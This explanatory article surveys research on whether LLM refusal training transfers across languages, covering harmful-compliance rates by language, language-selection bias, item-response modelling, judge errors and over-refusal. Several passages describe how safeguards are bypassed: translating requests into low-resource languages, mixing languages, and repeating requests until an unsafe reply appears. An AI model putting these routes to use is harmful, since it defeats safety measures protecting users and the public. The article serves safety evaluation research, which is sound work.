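When Miao and colleagues trained only the parameters belonging to safety pathways, under 1% of the total, Gemma-2-9B's average harmful rate on MultiJail fell from 12.32% to 2.29%. In their comparison, training the shared safety neurons lowered it to 3.30%. The difference is small, and in Chinese the neuron method was slightly better. Most standard methods left the average above 9%, so the case for training either pathways or neurons over using standard methods is stronger than the case for choosing pathways over neurons.

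### What the methods need from the target language

The published rates don't show which of the three methods works best, because the studies report different starting rates even for the same model and requests. Without any of the methods, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 39% of MultiJail's Bengali requests according to Yang and colleagues, 49.5% according to Miao and colleagues, and 65.7% according to *Who Transfers Safety?*. All three studies used GPT-4o as the judge, so the differences probably come from details such as the judge's instructions or the settings for generating replies.

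The methods also need different things from the target language:

| Method | Data in the target language | What the developers train |
|---|---|---|
| LASA | No safety data | A small network, then the model |
| Shared safety neurons | Translated harmful requests with refusals | The English safety neurons |
| Shared safety pathways | Harmful and harmless examples to find the pathways | The neurons that form the pathways |

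Machine translation makes safety data easy to produce in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, but it is least reliable for languages with little text. LASA avoids translating it into the target language, but depends on the model's understanding, which is also likely to be weakest in those languages. None of the three studies tested a language like Twi, where the models often failed to understand the requests at all.

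## When does the choice of languages make transfer look better than it is?

The same model can seem safe in nearly every language or unsafe in many, depending on which languages researchers test. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English. The table groups its rates in the other 13 languages:

| Group | Harmful compliance rate | Average |
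|---|---|---|
| European, Latin script | French 2.3%, Spanish 2.4%, Italian 2.6%, Dutch 3.0%, German 3.5%, Polish 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Other scripts | Russian 3.8%, Arabic 6.1%, Thai 10.0%, Chinese 11.9%, Japanese 25.0%, Korean 29.2% | 14.3% |
| Yoruba, Latin script | 82.9% | 82.9% |

With only the six European languages, a researcher would have found that the model complied about two percentage points more often than in English. The average over all 13 languages is 14.8%. If each group counts equally, it is 33.7%. These averages differ only in the weight *w* that each group *g* receives:

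$$\bar c=\sum_g w_g\,c_g$$

A transfer result is inflated when the estimate is higher than it would be for the languages the claim covers. A rate of 3.8% is therefore a reasonable basis for a claim about large European languages, but it makes a model look much too safe if the claim is about languages in general. These rates describe a finished model rather than transfer, but the choice of languages affects the average in the same way when researchers compare a model before and after training.

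Script does not seem to make the difference, although the first two groups suggest that it does. Including Yoruba with the other languages in Latin script raises their average to 15.1%, slightly above the average for other scripts. Russian and Polish are both Slavic languages, but the model complied less often in Russian, which uses Cyrillic, than in Polish. It also complied less often in Arabic than in Polish, although Arabic is unrelated to English and has its own script.

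The sample can't separate script from ancestry either. Every language in Latin script except Yoruba is Indo-European, and Russian is the only Indo-European language in another script, so the gap between 3.8% and 14.3% could come from script or ancestry. Separating the two would require a language such as Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters and has plenty of text but is unrelated to English.

The other two models show the same order. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.1% in the European languages, 17.9% in other scripts and 74.0% in Yoruba, and Gemma-2-9B averaged 1.8%, 4.6% and 56.6%. One language is too few to estimate the rate for all low-resource languages, but Yoruba is probably not an exception. Ivanova found even higher compliance in Bashkir and Tajik with a larger Qwen model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages had a success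 rate of 79% against GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

### Why European languages are easy cases

A language like German combines shared vocabulary, close relatedness to English and a large training share. Each of these advantages could make refusal seem to transfer, but they lead to different predictions about languages that nobody has tested:

| Possible reason for good results | Where transfer should then be weak | Useful test language |
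|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Languages with few words that look like English ones | Russian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters |
| Relatedness | Unrelated languages, even in Latin script | Vietnamese |
| Large training share | Languages with little text, even relatives of English | Irish |
| Earlier exposure to the language | Languages truly absent from the training data | One whose absence researchers have checked |

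Shared vocabulary could directly affect refusal. The word "bomb" is "Bombe" in German and "bomba" in Spanish, Italian and Polish. A model that has learned to refuse English requests about bombs might react to the familiar letters in these languages without having learned anything more general. A test in Thai would show whether refusal still works without this clue, although Thai also differs from English in ancestry and share of the training data.

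Related languages usually have similar words, so a study of German, Dutch and Spanish could hardly distinguish the effects of vocabulary from those of ancestry. Each language's share of the training data is an equally plausible explanation for the compliance rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of text in each language may have influenced the transfer they observed.

### Languages a model wasn't supposed to know

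Researchers sometimes report transfer to a language that was supposedly absent from a model's training data. Such a claim can be wrong because a dataset that is nominally in one language can contain text in others, a problem called language contamination.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for non-English text in six datasets used to pretrain the English models BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They ran a language-identification tool on each line of text, using only a sample of the largest dataset, and inspected 200 flagged lines from each dataset. Their estimates ranged from 300,000 to 406 million non-English tokens per dataset. Even C4, which its developers had filtered to remove other languages, contained some.

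Non-English text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's very large training dataset and 0.22% of T5's, and no single language other than English exceeded 0.15% of either. These estimates are uncertain. Most of the lines flagged as non-English were in another language, but about a quarter of those from a collection of stories were English, often short pieces of dialogue in non-standard spelling.

The researchers then tested the models in more than 50 languages. For the larger RoBERTa model, accuracy in labelling parts of speech correlated at 0.67 with the amount of text in the target language, but at only −0.30 with the language's grammatical distance from English. Much of what looked like transfer from English may therefore have come from text in the target language.

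The result was less clear for the other models. For the larger BERT model, the correlations were 0.31 with the amount of text and −0.38 with distance from English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute the difference to tokenisation, because BERT and T5 replace many characters from unfamiliar scripts with a marker for unknown text. They say that retraining the models on text known to be English would be a firmer test, but doubt that anyone can clean a large web dataset that thoroughly.

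Newer models train on far more text, so the same small share of the data contains more tokens. A language too rare to appear in Llama 2's published language table could still have contributed close to 100 million tokens.

Training a model on ordinary Swahili text doesn't invalidate an experiment on whether refusal transfers from English to Swahili, since the model must know some Swahili to understand the request. But it does limit the conclusion to languages the model already knows. Training on Swahili examples of refusals is a bigger problem, because Swahili is then a source language as well as a target language.

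Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has already had safety training in the languages used to test transfer. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a report. Twenty supported many languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and testing for only five. Researchers have more control over the data they add themselves. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, used a language-identification tool to remove training examples in the wrong language.

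### What twelve European languages can show

All 12 languages in the RefusEU experiments are Indo-European and use Latin script, so successful transfer among them may not extend to less similar languages. Failures to transfer are still informative. After English training, the larger Llama model gave harmful replies noticeably more often in Slovak and Slovenian than in English. If refusal doesn't transfer fully even between languages this similar, developers have good reason not to rely on English training for Amharic or Thai.

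Training in English removed most of the harmful replies across all the tested languages combined, but we can't infer from this how many it would remove in an unrelated language or one with a different script. The experiments also can't show whether script matters, because all the tested languages use the same one.

The high-resource and low-resource groups also differ in how closely they are related to English. The six high-resource languages are all Germanic or Romance, and the six low-resource languages are all Slavic or Baltic. When English training works less well in the second group, the reason could be the smaller amount of text or the greater distance from English. Training on the high-resource languages has the same problem, because the languages it leaves out have less data and also belong to different branches of the Indo-European family.

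Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their models in Chinese and Korean, but only on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Scores changed by less than one percentage point after the safety training, so the training did little damage to knowledge in these languages. The questions didn't measure whether refusal transferred to Chinese and Korean.

The study covers only 12 of the 24 official languages of the European Union, which the researchers mention as a limitation. Adding the other 12 would make the sample considerably more varied. Greek and Bulgarian use non-Latin scripts. Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Maltese use the Latin script, but the first three are Uralic and Maltese is Semitic. Irish is Indo-European but has relatively little data.

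### How many independent results do related languages give?

If refusal transfers to 12 related languages, this is weaker evidence than 12 independent confirmations, because languages that share words, grammar and a training history will often give similar results for the same reasons. Linguists have long had this problem when they look for general patterns. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of how languages use sounds to distinguish words, notes that it isn't statistically valid to treat related languages as independent observations.

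A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that results vary around the average for all languages with variance *σ²*, and that any two of the *n* languages in the sample have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar c)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent languages, the variance would be *σ²* divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent languages that would provide as much information:

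$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nobody has measured *ρ* for refusal, so the values here are assumptions. If *ρ* is 0.5, 12 languages provide as much information as 12/6.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. The table shows other cases:

| Languages tested | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

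Adding more languages of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of languages can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Adding unrelated languages helps much more. If the 12 languages came from four unrelated groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, each group would count as 1.5 languages and the whole sample as six.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem because it depends on how much the tested languages differ from one another. Llama's six European languages average 3.8%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 6.6%. The other seven non-English languages in the same study average 24.1%. The interval is narrow because five of the six European rates are almost the same, and it can't account for anything all six languages have in common.

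In practice, *ρ* will differ between pairs. One would expect a higher value for Czech and Slovak than for Czech and Portuguese. Even close relatives can differ, as Czech and Slovak did after English training, so *ρ* is unlikely to be close to 1 everywhere. If *ρ* for languages *i* and *j* is known, the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}}$$

where each language has a correlation of 1 with itself.

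Linguists use two main methods to correct for relatedness. One adds a separate adjustment for each language family to the statistical model. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), this captures only part of the dependence between related languages, because it treats German as equally close to Dutch and Hindi. The other method uses a family tree and models languages as more alike the more recently they split. *Computational Typology* uses a tree of 3,399 languages, while the study of sounds repeats its analysis on 1,000 plausible trees because the true one is uncertain.

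Neither method would fully solve the problem for language models, because a family tree doesn't show how much text developers collected in each language. Llama's refusals in Spanish and Italian may be alike because the languages share an ancestor, but also because developers had a lot of text in both.

### Which languages do researchers test?

Yong and colleagues surveyed safety research on language models at the main conferences and workshops in computational linguistics from 2020 to 2024. They collected nearly 300 publications, read them to identify the languages studied, and removed the 28% that did not concern safety. In 2020, six publications covered only English and one covered other languages. In 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered other languages. The gap grew from five publications to 83, although the share covering other languages did not shrink.

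English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Smaller languages usually appeared only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. The survey probably understates the dominance of English, because the researchers chose venues for their linguistic diversity.

Many readers can't tell which languages a result applies to. Of the publications that studied only English, 50.6% never named the language, while all the publications on other languages did. Lemofouet and colleagues add that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions, so researchers who rely on existing tests will tend to leave African languages out.

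Even studies that aim for variety often use a narrow set of languages. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) examined 110 papers that claimed to use typologically diverse languages, meaning languages that differ in structure. The papers shared no definition of the term, and many did not justify using it. Half of those that listed their languages used 11 or fewer, and one used only English, French and Spanish. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

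The survey by Ploeger and colleagues also shows how the choice of languages affects scores. Most languages in a popular set of multilingual tests mark grammar with suffixes, as English does with "-ed". To stop this type from dominating, the researchers averaged the scores within each type of word formation and then averaged across types. This lowered 21 of 25 scores, by up to 12.4 points, and raised the other four slightly. However, some types had only one language, so a single low score could lower the new average a lot.

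A larger experiment compares samples with something close to the full population. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, used a test in 1,506 languages that asks models to sort Bible verses into six topics. For the multilingual model XLM-R, they compared the average over all the languages with averages over 20 languages, which they chose in different ways:

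| Selection of 20 languages | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most common in earlier "diverse" studies | 59.7% |
| Random | 12.4% |
| Random, spread across families | 8.6% |
| Far apart in grammar (MaxMin) | 13.6% |
| Greatest total distance (MaxSum) | 5.9% |
| All 1,506 languages | 10.1% |

The model's score in the 20 most common languages was almost six times the true average. Random guessing would get about 17% right if the topics were equally common, so the model could evidently do very little in most languages. Developers also have the most text for the common languages, which probably explains most of the difference.

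A random draw of languages came about as close to the overall average as the more elaborate methods did, so avoiding convenience samples may be enough when the goal is to estimate an average. Deliberate selection is more useful for finding out why results differ or where a model fails.

### Choosing better test languages

To separate script, relatedness and resource level, a study needs languages that combine these properties in different ways. One possible set is:

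| Family and resource level | Latin script | Other script |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European, high-resource | German | Russian |
| Indo-European, low-resource | Irish | Tajik |
| Other family, high-resource | Vietnamese | Japanese |
| Other family, low-resource | Yoruba | Amharic |

Vietnamese and Japanese are both high-resource and unrelated to English, but they use different scripts. German and Vietnamese share a script, but only German is related to English. Vietnamese and Yoruba differ mainly in resource level. The 14 languages of Wang and colleagues cover only four of the eight combinations of script, ancestry and resource level. They include no high-resource language in Latin script that is unrelated to English, and no low-resource language in a non-Latin script.

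One language per combination is too few, because Amharic may differ from Japanese in ways unrelated to resource level. Three per combination would make 24 languages. With 572 requests per language, as in the same study, the total would be 13,728 requests, fewer than the 16,800 in the RefusEU test set. Finding people who can check the translations would be harder.

When training covers several languages, researchers should hold out whole language families for testing. Testing a Czech-trained model in Slovak does not show whether the training transfers to a very different language, even if Slovak was absent from the training data. Training on Indo-European languages and testing on Uralic or Semitic ones would be more informative, and swapping the families would then show whether the result depends on a particular choice.

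Family membership alone doesn't guarantee variety. In a database of grammatical features, Ploeger and colleagues found that the closest match for a language belonged to another family in 32% of cases. Their MaxMin method avoids close matches by measuring grammatical distance directly. It starts with two languages that are far apart, then repeatedly adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample *L* is furthest away:

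$$\ell_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{\ell\notin L}\;\min_{k\in L}\,d(\ell,k)$$

MaxSum instead adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already in the sample, which favours unusual languages and suits a search for the worst case. Neither method accounts for script or training data, so researchers would have to apply the chosen method within each combination in the table.

Resource classes are only a rough substitute for what a model has actually read. For models with open training data, researchers can count the tokens in each language and compare languages with similar amounts. If exact matches are hard to find, a regression can estimate the effects together:

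$$\log\frac{c_\ell}{1-c_\ell}=\beta_0+\beta_1 S_\ell+\beta_2\log T_\ell+u_{f(\ell)}$$

Here *c* is the compliance rate in language *ℓ*, *S* is 1 for non-Latin scripts and 0 for Latin, *T* is the number of training tokens, and *u* is an adjustment for the language's family *f*. If *β₁* is close to zero, script has little effect once training data and family are held constant. With only 14 languages, eight of them Indo-European, the estimates would be very uncertain.

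Romanised text tests the effect of script more directly because the language and the request stay the same. If a model refuses a Russian request more often in Latin letters than in Cyrillic, the letters or the tokens they form must affect refusal. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the model may have seen too little romanised Russian to understand the request. Using a language that people often write in Latin letters, such as Hindi, would reduce this problem. In the topic experiments by Blaschke and colleagues, converting all the text to Latin letters raised the average accuracy between languages only from 20.1% to 22.5%, so changing the script is unlikely to make up for every other difference between languages.

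Researchers should publish results for each group and each language, including the worst. Yong and colleagues show why, using published harmlessness scores for four older models in ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 compared with 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2, but its lowest score was 62.6, below PaLM-2's lowest of 70.1. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 despite scoring only 18.4 in Bengali.

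Missing languages can also change which model looks safer. Llama 2's average in that comparison, 77.5, is well above Vicuna's, but it leaves out Arabic and Bengali, for which Llama 2 had no scores. Over the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna averages 78.9.

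## What does a gap in refusal rates between languages measure?

Even with well-chosen test languages, researchers still have to work out why a model refuses less often in one than in another. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Its safety training may work less well in Bengali, but the translator may also have changed what some requests mean, and the judge may make more mistakes in Bengali. A single rate mixes several influences:

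| Influence | Example | Effect on the rate of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's safety | It refuses less readily in Bengali | Higher in Bengali |
| Hardness of the prompt | An indirect request is harder to recognise as harmful than a blunt one | A false gap if the languages have different prompts |
| Difficulty with the language | All models handle Javanese less well | Higher or lower |
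| Translation errors | "Hot-wire a car" becomes "warm a car" | Higher or lower |
| Cultural fit | A request mentions a US Social Security number | Higher or lower |
| Incomprehension | The reply has nothing to do with the request | Usually lower |
| The judge's mistakes | The judge overlooks harmful advice that follows a warning | Higher or lower |

These influences can also cancel out. A model that is less safe in Javanese but often misunderstands the language could have the same refusal rate in Javanese as in English.

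### A method from exam design

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of these influences with item response theory. Exam designers use this method to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time, so that a student who had harder questions doesn't look weaker. They also use it to find questions that are unfair to one group, such as a mathematics problem that assumes a knowledge of cricket. In the Stanford study, language models take the place of students, harmful prompts take the place of questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

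$$P_{ijL}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(A-D)}},\qquad A=\theta_j+\delta_{jL},\qquad D=\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i*, *j*, *L* | The prompt, the model and the language |
| *A*, *D* | The model's ability in language *L*, and the prompt's difficulty in that language |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |
| *θ* | The model's general ability to reply safely |
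| *δ* | The change in that ability in language *L* |
| *β* | How hard it is to reply safely to the prompt in English |
| *γ* | The extra difficulty of language *L* for all models and prompts |
| *τ* | The extra difficulty of this particular prompt in language *L* |

English is the reference language, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero there. An example with invented values shows how a prompt can be safe in English and unsafe in another language. Let *α* be 2, *θ* be 1 and *β* be 0, and add the other terms one by one:

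| Terms included | *α*(*A* − *D*) | Probability of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2.0 | 88% |
| The model is less able in the language (*δ* = −0.2) | 2 × (0.8 − 0) = 1.6 | 83% |
| The language is harder in general (*γ* = 0.2) | 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 | 77% |
| The prompt is harder in this language (*τ* = 1.5) | 2 × (0.8 − 1.7) = −1.8 | 14% |

Most of the fall comes from *τ*, so a developer should check this prompt and its translation before concluding that the model is unsafe in the language. If *α* were 0.5, the same differences would lower the probability only from 62% to 39%.

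The data alone can't determine all these terms. If *γ* rises by 0.5 and *τ* falls by 0.5 for every prompt in the language, all the probabilities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of *τ* are small and a few may be large.

They tested their choice of anchors on simulated data. When half the prompts truly differed in difficulty between languages, with a mix of harder and easier prompts like the one in their results, 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, compared with 50% for a random choice. When half the prompts were harder in the other language and none were easier, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than a random choice. The method may therefore fail if translation makes a large share of the prompts harder.

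*γ* and *δ* have a similar problem. If every model is less safe in Javanese, the equation can't show whether Javanese is difficult or all the models have weaker safety there. *τ* is a remainder that combines translation errors, cultural fit and some of the judge's mistakes, so the researchers needed separate checks to tell these apart.

### When English is the least safe language

The study used MultiJail, which contains 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models, mostly small and fast ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

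Many studies have found that models are least safe in low-resource languages, but 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful replies most often in English:

| Developer | Configurations | Harmful replies, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Google | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

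All 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models show this reversal, compared with 6 of the other 45, or 13%. If the ten languages were equally safe and their order were random, English would come last about 10% of the time. The four DeepSeek configurations are also a single model at different settings. The reversal appears in 6 of 16 models when each model is counted once.

Grok also strongly affects the average over all configurations, in which English was the least safe language. The Grok models gave harmful replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Since they make up about a quarter of the configurations, this difference alone raises the English average by 2.5 percentage points relative to the Bengali one. The difference was largest in the versions that don't reason before answering, which gave harmful replies to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali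 ones.

On a second test set, XSafety, a similar number of configurations (22 of 53) were least safe in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on the first set. The reversal is therefore not unique to Grok, and it depends on the prompts as well as the model. The XSafety results are less certain because the researchers collected only one reply per prompt.

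Both test sets consist of prompts written in English and then translated, so the prompts might simply work better in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it should have affected all the model families similarly. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the configurations with a reversal. The English replies gave detailed harmful help, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. This is good evidence that the models really refused more often in those languages, but it doesn't show why. Prompts originally written in Bengali or Swahili would be a better test.

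### Did the models refuse or just fail to understand?

A reply can also look safe because the model didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension, such as a statement that the model can't read the language or an answer unrelated to the prompt. They then removed these replies, along with those that the provider had blocked:

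| Language | Signs of incomprehension | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |

Incomprehension of this kind can't explain the reversal in Grok, which gave harmful replies less often in Javanese than in English. Even if every Javanese reply that showed incomprehension would otherwise have been harmful, the Javanese rate would rise only to about 19.5%, still below the English rate.

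However, the check counted any refusal or engagement with the content as a sign of understanding, so it would miss a model that recognised the word for "weapon", misread the rest and refused as a precaution. Besides Grok, the researchers report incomprehension only for GPT-4.1 mini, in 0.32% of its Javanese replies and in no other language. They give no figures for DeepSeek or Claude, so there is less evidence about the reversals in those models.

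The researchers say they left open-weight models out of the study to save money. (They count DeepSeek's chat model as closed, although the company publishes its models' weights.) Most of the evidence on refusal directions comes from small open-weight models, in which the gap is usually reversed. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied far more often in Yoruba than in English. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the models, prompts and languages all differ. But outside researchers can't inspect Grok's internals to check whether its refusals in Bengali depend on the same direction as those in English.

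### Some languages give less stable answers

Because each configuration answered every prompt ten times, Zhang and colleagues could also measure how much the replies varied. One measure is entropy. If *p* is the share of safe replies to a prompt, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy for a prompt is 0 if all ten replies are safe or all are unsafe, and 1 if they split evenly. Average entropy was lowest in English and higher in the low-resource languages, which also had more prompts with both safe and unsafe replies.

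Variation between replies matters for studies that collect only one reply per prompt. If a model answers a prompt safely seven times out of ten, a single reply will be unsafe 30% of the time. Over hundreds of prompts, such errors largely even out in the average. They are a bigger problem when a researcher wants to know which prompts fail in which language. A user who wants an unsafe reply can also repeat the request. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in five independent attempts is 83%.

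Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less safe. Models with a higher general ability to reply safely tended to give more varied replies (correlation 0.59). The researchers describe Grok's failures as more consistent.

### Translation errors and cultural fit

Zhang and colleagues compared *τ* with four automatic measures of translation quality to see whether poor translations explain why some prompts are harder in one language. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in *τ* (the square of the correlation).

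That figure probably understates the role of translation, because the automatic measures are unreliable. Their correlations with native speakers' ratings were weak, averaging 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali. But the native speakers' ratings were almost unrelated to *τ*, so the general conclusion seems sound.

The correlation across all prompts can be weak even when a few prompts contain serious translation errors. The native speakers rated 945 translations and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. Among the prompts with the highest *τ*, six were severely mistranslated. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about how to drink it secretly, and a Bengali question about selling drugs to children used a word for medicine. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence that it would answer the original.

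One faulty prompt can also distort a broader finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest values of *τ* cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 highest values, the average was 4.0 for theft and 2.2 for discrimination. But at least eight of the 18 theft values come from one prompt, about hot-wiring a car, in different languages. Without those eight, the theft average falls to about 2.1. The weapons average, 2.7, doesn't depend on this prompt, so there may still be a smaller difference between physical and abstract harms.

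A prompt can also be a poor cultural or conceptual fit for the target language even when the translation is accurate. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with very high *τ* and found such a mismatch in 12. One of these prompts mentioned the FBI and countries without an extradition agreement with the United States. The sample is small, and the researchers treat cultural fit as a plausible but unproven cause.

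Local law can also matter. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by national AI safety institutes in which Canadian researchers reviewed Cantonese replies to prompts about copyright. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so helping to copy the poem would have been legal in Canada.

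Translated tests also miss harms that their English authors didn't think of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Translating an English test set more accurately wouldn't reveal this failure unless the set already included a question about such products.

### How the judge can create a gap

Most studies use another language model to judge the replies. If *c* is the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of these that the judge detects, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

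$$q=cs+(1-c)f$$

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones in each language. If it detects 95% of the harmful replies in English and 70% in Telugu, the measured rates of harmful replies are 10.4% and 7.9%. Telugu looks safer only because the judge misses more harmful replies in Telugu.

Vij and colleagues report how often a judge disagreed with human annotators in ten languages. Disagreement was most common in Japanese (18.9% of replies), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), and was no more than 5% in four languages. The poor result for Japanese shows that how well a judge performs doesn't depend only on how much text exists in a language.

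The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, the user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the hair needed to contain and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

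The judge in the Stanford study, GPT-5.2, did better in a small check, agreeing with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 replies. But there were only 30 replies per language, the evaluators were two of the study's authors, and they relied on Google Translate for some languages. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies instead, GPT-4o mini's measured rate of harmful replies rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three judges also disagreed more often in Javanese (16.0%) than in English (9.5%) or Italian (7.3%). A difference of one or two percentage points between languages may therefore reflect the judge more than the model.

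### Is the refusal in the right language?

A judge can count a refusal as safe even if it is in the wrong language, as happened with the smaller retrained Llama model. The user may then miss a suggestion to seek other support. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore argue that the rate of harmful replies isn't enough for multilingual tests, and they also report language consistency, the share of replies in the language of the request.

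The two measures can be combined. If a share *k* of replies is in the right language and a share *h* is harmful, the share that is both safe and in the right language lies between *k* − *h* and the smaller of *k* and 1 − *h*. For the smaller Llama model that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained, this changes which training looks better in low-resource languages:

| Training | Harmful | In the right language | Safe and in the right language |
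|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3.3% | 47.3% | 44.0–47.3% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 70.3% | 64.3–70.3% |

Training in English produced fewer harmful replies, but training in all the languages gave far more users a safe reply in their own language. Which result matters more depends on the purpose. Someone assessing whether criminals could misuse the model would care mainly about harmful replies, whereas a developer of a public service in Slovak would also need the model to reply in Slovak. These two goals may conflict, since Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to stay in the user's language can make it less safe.

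### Does the model also refuse harmless requests?

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests, so researchers also need to report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. For example, Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused harmless requests in Amharic slightly more often than harmful ones.

Over-refusal can also explain an apparent improvement. Suppose new training raises the refusal rate for harmful Swahili requests from 40% to 90%. If the refusal rate for harmless Swahili requests stays at 2%, the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If it rises from 2% to 60%, much of the gain probably comes from a general tendency to refuse Swahili requests.

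The harmless requests should cover the same topics as the harmful ones and go through the same translation process. Otherwise, a model could tell them apart by subject or wording. Test sets of supposedly harmful requests also contain some harmless ones. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, it classed 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. In one, the user asks how to stop their credit card details from being used by criminals. A refusal would count as safe, although a helpful answer would be better.

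The format of a prompt can have a similar effect. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of 12 languages of India and its neighbours in which prompts that required a structured data format led to more refusals but didn't prevent attacks from succeeding.

### What developers and safety institutes test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both kinds of error. The company tested harmful and harmless requests on 16 topics in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The results cover all seven languages together:

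| Version | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Through the programming interface, without extra instructions | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| On claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

The version on claude.ai, which includes additional safety instructions, was safer but refused harmless requests about five times as often. Both over-refusal rates are very low, so this looks like a reasonable trade-off.

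The averages don't show whether the model is equally safe in each language. If every language had the same number of requests, a failure rate of 3.66% could mean 3.66% in all seven, or 25.6% in one and 0% in the other six. The second case is extreme, but only separate results for each language could rule it out. The languages cover six scripts and several families, making them more varied than a purely European set. But all seven have plenty of training text, so the test can't show how safe the model is in a language with less, such as Yoruba or Tajik.

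Users also sometimes mix languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, lists mixed languages, dialects and changes of script among the factors that can weaken safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards in up to 40% of cases. A test that uses only single-language prompts would miss this weakness.

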